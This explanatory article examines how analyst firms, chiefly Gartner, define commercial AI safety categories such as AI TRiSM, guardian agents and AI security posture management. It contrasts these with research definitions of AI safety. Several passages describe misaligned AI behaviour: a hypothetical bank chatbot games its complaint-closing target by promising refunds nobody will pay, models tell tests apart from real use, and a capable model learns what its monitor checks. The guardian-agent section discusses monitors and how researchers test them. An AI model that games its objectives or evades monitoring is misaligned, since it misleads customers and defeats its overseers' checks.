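# Commercial category labels such as AI TRiSM and the boundaries of "AI safety" in industry

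## What AI safety means, and how analyst firms define software markets

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Researchers, governments and software companies all use the phrase, but not always for the same work. A bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot can buy a filter for the chatbot's answers, a scanner that looks for weak security settings, or a program that keeps compliance records, and the seller of any of these may advertise it as AI safety.

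Buyers usually encounter such products under the name of a market category, such as AI security posture management or AI governance platforms. AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management) is a broader label that covers several such categories. Many of them are drawn up by analyst firms, research companies that advise businesses on buying technology. AI TRiSM comes from one of these, the American firm Gartner. There are therefore two sets of definitions to understand, the ones researchers debate for their field and the ones analysts use to sort products for paying clients.

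### A narrow meaning and a broad one

In the narrow sense, AI safety deals with accidents, catastrophes and misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes the field in roughly these terms, as a young community that formed around the fear that AI systems could endanger humans and society. At that time the field had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning conferences.

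The broad sense of AI safety covers any harm from AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and the spread of false information. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend it in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that the field often acts as if a narrower one were correct. One of their examples is a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which uses "the AI safety problem" to mean the threat that advanced systems pose to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. They also reject limiting AI safety to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. That limit would exclude much of the theory about why an intelligent agent might seek power.

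They judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains why the recognised research topics belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Studies of robustness (whether a model still behaves well on odd or hostile inputs) and interpretability (what goes on inside it) bear on both small and large harms, so a definition tied to future catastrophe would exclude much of the field's standard work. Small and large harms can also share a cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text it learned from.

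For the second, they imagine three research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm it expects them to prevent. Another does the same but considers only projects on future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Each restriction excludes some projects that would have reduced harm, so the unrestricted community should do best.

That conclusion assumes the community can compare very different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers can do and assess technical work much more easily on existing systems. They count this in favour of the broad definition, but it is also a concern, because a community that ranks projects by merit may drift towards the harms it can already measure, which don't include the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet.

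Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad, but it excludes work on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on transparency as a value in itself. Under their definition, commercial software that documents a company's compliance with a law counts as AI safety only if its purpose is to reduce harm, and records do not reduce harm unless someone acts on them.

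Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar position by counting papers. They searched two academic databases, added influential work that the search had missed, and after screening kept 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on mislabelled or unusual data. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, as well as the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. From this they argue that AI safety continues the older safety work of fields such as aviation. They also argue that equating it with existential risk puts off researchers who come to safety from another direction, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the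 predictions of catastrophe.

The way the papers were found weakens the support these numbers provide. The search covered papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Because "robust" is a common word in statistics, the search was likely to return many papers about noisy data. It also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of misalignment takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the cutoff date and the missing forums, and say they do not mean to diminish existential risk as a subject. Their review shows that a large body of research on ordinary failures is called safety research, but it cannot show how much work on misalignment exists.

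People who hold to the narrow meaning can also reply that misalignment differs in kind from the other harms. A safeguard against a misaligned model has to work even when the model is trying to get past it, a problem that a filter for hate speech does not face. If "AI safety" covers both, a company can truthfully report progress on AI safety while nobody there works on misalignment, and outsiders will not notice.

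Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that research on catastrophes would lose priority under the broad definition. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. They argue that the narrow definition also allows a form of what critics call safetywashing, because if "safety" refers only to distant catastrophes, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation. Evasion seems possible under either definition. But their answer concerns how to rank research projects, and a buyer reading a product page has a different problem, since the word "safety" there doesn't specify which harm the product addresses. The broad definition works reasonably well for a field of research but is too coarse for judging a product, so buyers have to ask about misalignment separately.

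Official usage falls somewhere between the two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that a group of governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Despite this wide definition, the report covers less than the 2025 edition did. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as topics. It still covers scams, cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy, a much wider range than misalignment alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, similarly includes both building "trustworthy, secure and reliable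 systems" and assessing loss-of-control risk in AI safety.

### Safety, security, trust and governance

Product names string these words together as if they were near-synonyms, so it helps to apply each of them to the bank's chatbot.

If a bank's chatbot assures a customer that a fraudulent investment is sound and she loses her savings, that is a failure of safety, because the system has harmed someone. If an attacker uses a cleverly worded request to make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance, that is a failure of security, which protects an AI system and the data it handles from attackers and leaks. Trust is a looser term for whether people have good grounds to rely on the chatbot. One part of trust that engineers can test is reliability, which Bengio and colleagues define as consistently performing the intended function under the intended conditions. A chatbot that quotes a different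 loan rate each time a customer asks would fail on trust even if nobody lost money. Governance concerns the bank more than the software, and covers who approved the chatbot, which laws apply to it, who reviews its mistakes, and who has the authority to switch it off.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A chatbot that no outsider can tamper with may still give ruinous advice, and a bank may keep complete records and still approve a bad system. They also overlap. The leaked balance harms a customer, so the security failure is also a safety failure under the broad definition. A security software vendor can therefore justify using the word "safety" by at least one respectable definition.

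The chatbot would be misaligned if it pursued the target it was given at the expense of what the bank wanted. For example, the bank might tune it to close as many complaints as possible. The chatbot learns that customers go away if it promises them a refund, so it starts promising refunds that nobody will pay. No attacker is involved, the paperwork is in order, and each message is polite and fluent.

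### What Gartner sells, and to whom

Gartner sells research and advice, mostly by subscription. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the company took in $6.5 billion in 2025. About $5.1 billion of that came from its "Insights" segment, whose clients pay for access to reports and the analysts who write them. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. Gartner had 13,300 client enterprises in the Insights segment at the end of the year and held more than 200,000 conversations with clients about AI.

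Gartner's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its yearly filing with the US securities regulator, describes its largest sales division as selling to "users and providers of technology". In that year's letter to shareholders, Gartner put technology vendors at a little under a quarter of its contract value, the measure it uses for subscription business. That share may be growing. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), the chief financial officer tells investors that contract value from vendors rose by a mid-single-digit percentage, while the total rose 1%. Vendors pay for help with which products to back, how to price them and how to bring them to market. Gartner therefore advises companies on how to sell AI governance software while also advising customers such as banks on which products to buy.

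Gartner states in its *FAQ* on vendor ratings that being a client has no effect on whether a vendor appears in its reports or where it ranks. Its ombudsman's office takes complaints, and Gartner (2025) adds that all vendors under consideration receive a market's definition and entry criteria at the same time, before the research begins. Scholars have studied the firm's influence, and vendors have sued over it. But Gartner's choice of subjects may affect a category's boundaries more than any favouritism in its ratings. Its annual report describes software that analyses clients' searches and questions to find the topics in highest demand, after which analysts "write to those priorities". A concern gets a category when enough paying clients share it, and the people whom a client's chatbot might mislead are not usually Gartner subscribers.

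### From a report to a shortlist

Vendors constantly cite three types of Gartner report in their publicity. One is the Hype Cycle, a curve that shows how expectations about a technology rise and fall. Gartner (2003) dates it to 1995. The curve has five phases: an "Innovation Trigger", when usable products often do not exist, a peak of inflated expectations, a "Trough of Disillusionment", a slope of growing understanding, and a plateau where mainstream adoption takes off. Clients use it to decide when to buy a technology.

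A Gartner Market Guide covers a market that is too new or too settled for a ranking to be much use. Gartner says the guide defines the market, explains what clients can expect from it in the short term, and describes "representative vendors" without rating them. In a young field like AI governance, a Market Guide can give a category its first formal definition.

Gartner's Magic Quadrant rates vendors on two axes, Ability to Execute and Completeness of Vision, and sorts them into Leaders, Challengers, Visionaries and Niche Players. It uses 15 weighted criteria. Seven cover execution, including the product, the vendor's viability, its pricing and its customers' experience. The other eight cover vision, including the vendor's understanding of the market, its sales strategy and its innovation. Gartner describes Visionaries as vendors that share its view of how the market will develop but have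 yet to prove that they can deliver, so the chart partly measures agreement with Gartner. None of the 15 criteria is harm reduction, and although an analyst could consider evidence of it when assessing the product, a vendor can score well on most of the criteria without any.

A fourth type, the Emerging Market Quadrant, now sits between the Market Guide and the Magic Quadrant. Rockhold dates it to mid-2024 in *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence*, a newsletter for people who manage vendors' relations with analysts. Rockhold explains that Market Guides often did too little, too slowly, to help clients judge vendors in fast-moving fields.

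Now suppose the bank wants software to supervise its chatbot. Its technology staff might consult a Hype Cycle to decide whether to buy this year or wait. If the category is new, they take the definition and the list of representative vendors from a Market Guide and invite a few of those vendors to demonstrate their products. If it is established, they start from the Magic Quadrant. Gartner calls this a first step and warns that a niche player may suit a buyer better than a leader. In the interactive version, the bank can change the weights on the criteria to redraw the chart around its own needs. The staff then narrow the list to a handful of vendors using supporting materials, such as user reviews and Gartner's comparisons of products by use case, and perhaps a call with an analyst.

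Before comparing products, an analyst firm excludes any that fall outside its category definition, however well they work. Vendors who want to be listed therefore have a reason to build the functions the definition names. Buyers can see the results without a subscription because vendors can license a report and give it away, as a former Gartner analyst now working for a vendor explains in ITSM.tools' *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant*. Vendors can also use a mention without a rating in their marketing. *Tips for messaging your Market Guide Reprint* encourages representative vendors to cite their inclusion to "enhance credibility".

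### Four questions to ask of a product

If a product appears in one of these reports, the bank can conclude that it has certain functions and that its vendor is relevant to Gartner's clients. The bank needs other information to judge how the product relates to AI safety in either sense.

1. Whose harm does it reduce? A tool may protect the bank from fines and leaks, or its customers from bad advice, or people who have never dealt with the bank at all. One product can do several of these, but usually it does one of them much better than the others.

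2. Who pays for it? The bank will pay to avoid its own losses. It has less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, unless a law or the fear of scandal turns that harm into a cost for the bank.

3. What evidence shows that it works? Customer reviews and a good position on a chart show that buyers are satisfied. A measured fall in harmful outcomes, preferably by someone other than the vendor, is much better evidence and much rarer. Tests before launch have a weakness of their own, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

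4. Would it help if the model itself acted against its developers' intentions? Take the chatbot that promises refunds. The record-keeping program would list it as approved, and the security scanner would find nothing wrong with its settings. A filter for abusive language would let every message through. Software that compared the chatbot's promises with the refunds the bank actually paid would catch it, at least until a more capable model learned what the software was checking.

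## AI TRiSM, Gartner's umbrella category

AI TRiSM covers a broad group of tools and practices that keep AI systems within the rules of the companies using them. It can include inventories of AI models, privacy tools and filters on chatbot answers. Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst with a background in cybersecurity and fraud, started the firm's coverage of the subject, according to her Gartner staff profile, *Avivah Litan*.

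### Origins and editions

Gartner was using the name by June 2022, when Litan gave security leaders five priorities in SiliconANGLE's *How to manage artificial intelligence risk and security* (2022). They should list every AI model in the company, teach staff about the risks, protect the data that models learn from, monitor models in operation, and defend them against attack. Litan worried most that companies were running models that only their data scientists understood, often trained on large amounts of sensitive data.

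The category reached a wider audience that October, when Gartner (2022) named it one of ten strategic technology trends for 2023. The announcement cited a survey in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 41% of organisations had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and according to Gartner's profile of Litan, demand for the AI TRiSM work has been strong ever since.

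Gartner has published several editions of its Market Guide for AI TRiSM. One is dated 16 January 2023, according to Anonos, a privacy software company that appeared in it. Gartner published another, by Litan and five colleagues, on 18 February 2025. Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025), a blog post from a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, calls the 2025 guide the third edition, so the January 2023 guide was probably the second. A Japanese version followed in October 2025.

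Inclusion in the 2023 guide depended on marketing as much as on technology. Gartner listed Anonos as a privacy vendor because its software replaces personal data with altered copies that hide customers' identities. But the guide left out vendors with a similar range of privacy techniques if they did not focus on AI.

Gartner has addressed AI TRiSM to different managers over time. Litan wrote for security and risk leaders in 2022, the January 2023 guide advised data and analytics leaders, and the 2025 guide advised "AI leaders". All of these managers work for the companies that use the AI and pay for the AI TRiSM tools.

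### How the definition changed

Seldon, which sells software for running and monitoring models, quotes the definition from the January 2023 guide. Lasso Security (2025), which sells security for generative AI, quotes the one from the 2025 guide. Litan gives another version in *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, an article from early 2023.

| Date | Text | What AI TRiSM consists of | Qualities it should secure |
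|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Trends for 2023, Gartner | New capabilities and measures, which several business units introduce together | Reliability, trustworthiness, security, data protection |
| January 2023 | Market Guide, quoted by Seldon | Several software segments | Model governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, security, data protection |
| Early 2023 | Article by Litan | A framework of solutions, techniques and processes | Model governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy, privacy |
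| February 2025 | Market Guide, quoted by Lasso Security | Four layers of technical capabilities that support company policies | AI governance, trustworthiness, fairness, safety, reliability, security, privacy, data protection |

Only the 2025 version lists safety. Litan had already put the word "safe" in a title, but the definition in that article does not include it. Gartner (2025) repeated the new list in a press release that August, without explaining what safety means or how it differs from reliability or security. The addition may not have been a considered change. An undated Gartner web article, *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models*, describes the newer layers, but its definition includes robustness and efficacy but not safety. A buyer therefore can't conclude from the new word that the products began to prevent a new kind of harm.

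A less visible but more important change is in the software's role. In the 2023 guide, the software was meant to ensure fairness, reliability and other qualities directly. In the 2025 guide, it supports company policies that help to assure those qualities, so a product can now meet the definition even if the policy it enforces is poor.

The kind of AI Gartner had in mind also seems to have changed. The 2023 guide sorted tools into four groups: explaining and monitoring models, privacy, application security, and ModelOps, which is the routine work of deploying and maintaining models. These groups suit a company that has its own models and data scientists. By 2025 many companies were using chatbots and assistants that ran on another firm's model. They couldn't examine those models' internals, but they could monitor the inputs and outputs, and the 2025 guide has a separate layer for that work.

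### One question through four layers

The four layers are AI governance, AI runtime inspection and enforcement, information governance, and infrastructure. The first two are new to AI and are partly merging into a separate market, according to Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a vendor's page about the 2025 guide. The other two apply established technology to AI. Gartner also set four mandatory features, which Mindgard lists as a catalogue of all the AI in use, a map of the data it uses, continuous testing, and runtime inspection and enforcement.

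Suppose that someone in a bank's marketing department asks the staff chatbot which mortgage customers have missed a payment this year.

Much of the work happens before anyone types the question. Under AI governance, the bank catalogues the chatbot and the model it runs on. The data map shows that the chatbot can search the mortgage department's files. Testers ask it sample questions before launch and repeat them afterwards, because a new version of the model may answer differently. If they ask for a list of customers in arrears, they may find that the chatbot will give it to anyone.

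Information governance deals with the file that holds the answer. The bank labels it confidential and restricts it to the team that handles missed payments. If the chatbot searches only the files that the person asking may open, it will find nothing for an employee in marketing. But if someone shared the file with the whole company years ago, the chatbot will find it in seconds, even though the employee might never have come across it otherwise.

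The infrastructure layer protects the systems that carry the question to the model and return the answer. The bank must guard the digital key that identifies its chatbot to the model's supplier and secure the networks and computers involved. It may also use confidential computing, which isolates data during processing so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. These protections are the same whatever the employee asks. None of the four mandatory features is specific to this layer.

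Runtime inspection and enforcement happens while the chatbot is answering. Prompt Security (2025), another vendor in the guide, describes software that examines inputs, outputs and connections for violations of policy or of expected behaviour. The software can then block the answer, repair it automatically or pass it to a person. Here it might notice that a marketing account is asking about arrears, or remove account numbers from the draft answer. It has to act quickly enough that staff don't give up on the chatbot. According to Prompt Security, Gartner noted that the vendor's products use small language models and rules of thumb to keep the delay short.

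The bank can then use the record of the blocked answer to correct the file's permissions and add the question to its tests. Because the layers back each other up, a mistake in one need not cause a leak.

Companies often have to assemble this protection from several products. Mindgard reports Gartner's finding that no single vendor dealt with every AI risk, and in the same post presents its own product as having capabilities in all four layers. Both statements can be true, because a product can address some risks in each layer without addressing all of them. But a vendor's claim to support the whole framework gives a buyer little idea of how well the product performs any one task.

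### The company's policy as the standard

At each step, the bank checks the chatbot against rules the bank itself has set. The five-step framework in Gartner's web article starts with the company establishing accountability and defining its own policies, and AI TRiSM technology enters at the fourth step to enforce them. Isoda's (2025) summary in *AI TRiSMのマーケット・ガイド*, the Japanese version of the guide, also describes the four layers as capabilities that enforce AI governance policies. Lasso Security lists "enterprise intent" as what AI actions should align with.

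Now suppose the bank changes its policy to let marketing staff see who has missed payments, because it wants to offer those customers expensive short-term loans. The file's permissions now include marketing, the chatbot passes its tests, and the runtime software finds no violation, so the employee gets the list. All four layers have worked as intended, but some customers who were already in difficulty end up deeper in debt.

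There are good reasons to build the tools this way. Software needs a definite rule to enforce, and a company's policy can supply one, whereas an instruction to avoid harm is too vague. Gartner also advises companies to align their policies with ethical standards, regulation and their own tolerance for risk. Where the law forbids predatory lending, the bank's policy should forbid it too. Litan's 2023 article includes harm to individuals among the results of poorly managed AI, and customers benefit when software stops a leak of their data.

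That still leaves out any harm that neither the law nor self-interest has led the company to include in its policy. Gartner's web article describes two primary risks of using AI. One is the exposure of sensitive data, and the other is inaccurate, illegal or otherwise unwanted results that lead to bad outcomes for "enterprise users". Harm to a customer whom the bank misleads with authorised software does not fit easily into either category.

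The approach also depends on companies having policies worth enforcing. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's 2026 AI Governance Hype Cycle* (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 34% of organisations had well-defined governance structures and policies but only partly followed them. Another 22% relied on basic or improvised policies. Enforcement software could help the first group considerably, but the second would need to write better policies first.

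The policy standard does cover some misaligned behaviour. For example, a bank's customer chatbot might learn to close complaints by promising refunds that nobody will pay. If the bank has a rule that only staff may promise refunds, runtime software can block the promises even if nobody knows why the model makes them. But someone at the bank has to think of the rule first. The software also does not change the model, so the chatbot may start closing complaints in some other way that the rules do not mention.

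### Two forecasts and their evidence

Gartner attaches numerical forecasts to its categories, and vendors repeat them in their marketing. In September 2023, Gartner (2023) repeated an almost year-old prediction that organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50% improvement by 2026 in their models' adoption, business goals and user acceptance. Seldon cites the prediction from a Gartner article of 19 October 2022, and Anonos quotes it from the January 2023 guide.

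With 2026 almost over, nobody seems to have published a test of Gartner's forecast. The press release gives no baseline, so the 50% improvement could be over the same company's earlier models or over those of less careful companies. It also applies one percentage to three different outcomes: adoption, which might mean the number of models in daily use; user acceptance, which would require a survey; and business goals, which vary from one company to the next. To check the forecast, Gartner would also have to decide which organisations had put trust and security into practice.

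The nearest evidence is the survey behind the October 2022 announcement. In it, organisations that actively managed AI risk, privacy and security moved more of their AI projects from trial into production and got more business value from them. This fits the forecast but is only a correlation. A company with experienced staff and a good budget would probably manage its risks better and finish more projects anyway. Separating the effect of AI TRiSM from that of good management would require comparing similar companies before and after they adopted such measures.

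In July 2026 Gartner published a similar forecast. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects companies that implement AI governance to outperform competitors without it by 25% in AI adoption by 2029. This forecast is easier to test because it has a comparison group and a single outcome, though someone would still have to define both. Neither forecast is about harm, so a bank could fulfil the 2023 prediction with a popular and profitable chatbot that gives its customers bad advice.

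In the other widely quoted forecast, from the 2025 guide, Gartner predicted that internal violations of company policy, rather than malicious attacks, would cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions through 2026. It counts oversharing of information, unacceptable use and "misguided AI behavior" as internal violations.

Some evidence is consistent with this. @IT's *生成AIやAIエージェントが急速に一般化した今、待ち受けるセキュリティリスク* (2026) reports that Gartner surveyed 175 employees between May and November 2025. More than 57% used personal AI accounts for work, and 33% admitted to entering sensitive information into unapproved tools. Mindgard also reports Gartner's finding that attacks on company AI were still uncommon in early 2025, while internal oversharing was widespread. If a third of employees enter sensitive information into unapproved tools even occasionally, violations could easily outnumber attacks.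 But the survey did not count attacks, so it can't confirm a share of 80%, and any count would miss the attacks that nobody noticed.

The forecast is also partly true by definition. An AI transaction is unauthorised when company policy does not permit it, so most things that go wrong without an attacker will count as policy violations. A share of transactions is also not a share of damage, because one attacker who copies a customer database may do more harm than a thousand employees who each paste a paragraph into an unapproved chatbot.

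The third type of internal violation, misguided AI behaviour, is the most relevant to AI safety. The forecast groups an AI system's unrequested deletion of files with an employee's careless use of a public chatbot. More misaligned behaviour would therefore make the forecast more accurate, but the reason would not be visible in the combined figure.

The sentence reappeared in February 2026, as quoted in Silverfort's *Gartner® Report*, with "AI transactions" changed to "AI agent transactions" and the end date moved from 2026 to 2028. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as sending messages or moving money, so it can go wrong in more ways than a chatbot that only answers questions. Gartner still kept the figure at 80%, and does not seem to have published a count that would show whether its original forecast was right. In its standard notice, which Silverfort reprints on the same page,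 Gartner asks readers to treat its research as opinion and not as fact, which is a sensible way to read both forecasts.

### The label's progress, and AI security platforms

Gartner (2023) included AI TRiSM in its 2023 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, and Gartner also named it a top trend for 2024. In June 2024, Gartner (2024) rated its benefit as high. By August 2025 it was at the Peak of Inflated Expectations on the Hype Cycle for AI, and Gartner expected it to reach mainstream adoption within five years. In July 2026, a new Hype Cycle for AI Governance still put it two to five years from mainstream adoption.

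In October 2026 Gartner Japan again placed AI TRiSM at the peak, this time on a new chart of security technologies for the Japanese market, according to @IT's *「異常検知はもう通用しない」 フロンティアAIが覆すセキュリティの前提、ガートナーが警鐘* (2026). AI governance and runtime defence were also at the peak. The charts cover different fields and countries, so they do not form a single curve. But in Japan at least, Gartner thought expectations of AI TRiSM were still at their highest four years after it first appeared among the top trends.

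Gartner has been listing some of the contents of AI TRiSM under other names. In the 2025 guide, AI governance was the first of AI TRiSM's four layers. The July 2026 Hype Cycle groups AI governance platforms with the oversight of AI agents, and places AI TRiSM under "Advancing AI security" along with mechanistic interpretability, which is also a research subject in AI safety. Gartner (2026) divided spending on securing AI into segments that August, and AI TRiSM was not one of them. But the name remains in use. A January 2026 Gartner report on the best-funded start-ups "in AI TRiSM" includes Mindgard.

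One of the newer names is the AI security platform, which Gartner (2025) included in its top trends for 2026. Such a platform protects both the AI services a company buys and the applications it builds. It shows the company what AI it has, enforces rules on its use, and guards against risks such as data leaks, prompt injection and "rogue agent actions". In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.

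This is narrower than AI TRiSM. It leaves out fairness and trustworthiness and covers roughly the runtime layer, with some of the inventory work from the governance layer. For a conference session in June 2026, Gartner (2026) narrowed the risks further to data leakage, use of a chatbot for unrelated topics, prompt injection, jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model ignore its rules) and leaks of a chatbot's hidden instructions. Someone outside the model causes most of these. The label is therefore more accurate than AI TRiSM for a buyer who wants security, but it offers less to one worried about the model itself.

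Gartner expects more than half of enterprises to use AI security platforms by 2028. Cato Networks' *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2026*, a vendor's page about the trend, puts the 2025 figure at less than 10%. This forecast is easier to check than the promise of a 50% improvement because it has a baseline and a date, but it measures adoption rather than protection.

Gartner left the platforms off its 2027 list, published in November 2026. Mynavi News' *2027年のテクノロジートレンドは大規模定量モデルやソブリンテックなど10項目* (2026) reports that the new list instead includes AI agent identity, or control over who has authorised an agent, for what purpose, and within what limits. Gartner chooses new trends each year, so the change does not mean that the platforms have failed, but it does fit a wider turn towards agents. In October, Gartner (2026) wrote that the defining question of the year was whether a company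 could account for what its AI was doing and what it cost.

### Guardian agents

Guardian agents are AI systems that supervise other AI systems. In a June 2025 press release, Gartner (2025) divided their work into three types. Reviewers check what an AI system has written for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what it does, so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block its actions and permissions while it is working.

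At the bank, a reviewer might compare the interest rate in a draft reply with the official rate. A monitor could record every refund that the chatbot promises and alert a manager when the number rises. A protector could stop an agent from making a payment, or take away its access to the payment system.

Litan argued for them on the grounds that people cannot keep up with large numbers of agents that communicate at high speed. Few companies had that many agents yet. In a May 2025 Gartner poll of 147 technology leaders, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen agents and another 4% had deployed more. Gartner was defining a market for supervisors while most potential buyers had few or no agents, which gave it considerable freedom to decide what the products should be.

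The first Market Guide for Guardian Agents followed in February 2026, on the 24th according to Silverfort and the 25th according to The Hacker News (2026). Holistic AI, one of the vendors in the guide, quotes a definition of guardian agents as a blend of AI governance and runtime controls within AI TRiSM, so they combine the two new layers of that framework. The standard is still each organisation's own, since Gartner recommends guardian agents to organisations that want to enforce "their own specific acceptable use policies".

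An unofficial summary, ai-era.pages.dev's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, lists three mandatory groups of features. A product has to keep a traceable record of agents and their owners, assess their condition continuously, and inspect and control their actions as they work. By this account, a product that only monitors no longer qualifies, even though monitoring was one of the three types eight months earlier. The summary also puts the checks in order, with fixed rules first because they are cheap and fast, then statistical analysis of behaviour, and finally a language model's judgement, which costs the most. A guardian agent may therefore work much like ordinary software in simple cases.

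Gartner's market forecast changed as quickly as the definition. In June 2025 it predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, but the 2026 guide lowers this to at least 6%. The guide also predicts that by 2029, in more than 70% of organisations, independent guardian agents will make almost half of the existing security systems that protect agents' activities unnecessary. Most companies had not deployed any agents when Gartner collected the survey data for the guide, so there was little experience to support such a specific prediction.

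Guardian agents are the part of AI TRiSM closest to a subject that safety researchers study, the use of AI to supervise AI. Both start from the problem that AI systems produce more work than people can check. Gartner includes an evaluation of "agent alignment" among the runtime features. Here, an aligned agent is one that keeps to the goals and limits its company has set. Researchers use the word similarly, but they also ask what goals a model has learned, which may become visible only in situations that no company policy covers.

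They also make different assumptions about the system under supervision. In its 2025 release, Gartner warns of stolen credentials, fake websites, manipulated data, and agents that deviate because of internal flaws or outside triggers. Most of these are attacks or malfunctions. Some safety research instead assumes that a capable model may be working against the people who run it. Researchers test a supervisor by having a model misbehave on purpose and counting how often the supervisor catches it and how often it raises a false alarm. A vendor can have every feature in the Market Guide without publishing these figures, so the buyer has to ask for them.

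Gartner and safety researchers also mean different things by independence. Gartner wants guardian agents to be independent of the companies that host a customer's other agents, because each host's safeguards cover only its own cloud. This matters in practice to a bank that uses several suppliers. A safety researcher cares more about whether the guardian agent shares the weaknesses of the model it supervises. A guardian agent from a separate company may run on the same underlying model as the bank's chatbot, and may therefore accept the same false statements.

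Gartner's 2026 guide proposes five controls in case a guardian agent itself goes wrong, including giving it no more access than it needs, filtering what it reads, and logging everything it does. These would limit the damage if an attacker took over the agent or if it blocked legitimate work, but they would not make it better at judging the agents it supervises.

Researchers also use AI supervision during training, where one model helps people assess another model's answers so that the second learns to behave better. A guardian agent is usually added after training, and its buyer often has no access to the underlying model. At the bank, it could block the chatbot's false promises of refunds before customers see them. To stop the chatbot from making those promises at all, the bank or its supplier would have to change the training target that led it to make them.

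## AI security posture management

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is a category of software that lists the AI systems a company runs, checks how the company has set them up, and shows where an attacker could get in. It supplies much of the inventory that Gartner asks for under AI TRiSM, but the name seems to have come from cloud security vendors.

### Where the name came from

Wiz (2023), a cloud-security company, announced AI security posture management (AI-SPM) on 16 November 2023 as an addition to its platform. In a later guide, *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, Wiz says it coined the term. The security analyst Berthoty (2025), in *AI Security Market Report*, credits "CNAPP vendors like Wiz". A CNAPP, or cloud-native application protection platform, combines several tools for securing cloud software. Berthoty's account broadly supports Wiz's claim, though Wiz has an interest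 in having been first and somebody may have used the phrase earlier.

Wiz also claimed to be the first CNAPP vendor with such features. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) disputed this, naming four companies that had already begun to add AI protections. Two of them soon adopted the name AI-SPM as well. Orca Security (2024) launched its product in March 2024, and Palo Alto Networks (2024) announced one in May. Palo Alto's product went on general sale that August, and the company's *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024) described AI-SPM as "an emerging category".

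AI security posture management (AI-SPM) extends two existing sets of security checks to AI. Its name copies theirs, and is easy to mistake for one of Gartner's because Gartner helped to establish both. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks the settings of rented computing infrastructure. Gartner described it in January 2019 as concentrating on "security assessment and compliance monitoring" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *what is cloud security posture management*, 2019). Data security posture management (DSPM) does similar work for stored data, and IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* traces it to Gartner's 2022 Hype Cycle for Data Security. Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022) quotes that report's definition, which says that DSPM shows where sensitive data is, who has access to it, how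 people have used it, and how secure its storage is.

"Posture" is an older security term. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security posture* as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, given the people, equipment and policies it has to defend them and to react when the situation changes. Posture tools usually measure only settings, permissions and known flaws. For a house, this would mean checking which doors are unlocked and who has keys. A house could do badly on this check for years without being burgled.

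### How the tools work

Vendors divide the work up differently, but the order is much the same.

1. **Connect.** The company gives the tool permission to read its cloud accounts. Wiz's tool works without separate software on each machine, so it can cover a whole account quickly.

2. **Discover.** The tool lists the company's models, datasets, agents and endpoints (the network addresses where other programs send requests to a model). Google Cloud's *AI Protection overview* also includes servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Vendors call the resulting list an AI bill of materials. Microsoft describes discovery as arguably the principal role of AI-SPM, since a security team can't protect a model it doesn't know about. In Wiz's own surveys, 25% of organisations could not see which AI services they were running.

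3. **Map access.** For each item, the tool works out which people, programs and networks can reach it, and what data it can reach in turn.

4. **Compare settings with rules.** In its launch post, Wiz gives two examples of settings that break a rule: an endpoint with no encryption and a data scientist's online notebook with a public internet address. The tool also checks model files for known vulnerabilities and training data for passwords and personal details.

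5. **Rank attack paths.** An attack path is a chain of weaknesses that an intruder could follow from one system to the next. A badly configured interface on a test model matters less than the same mistake on a model that customers use and that can read sensitive data, so the tool puts the second one higher.

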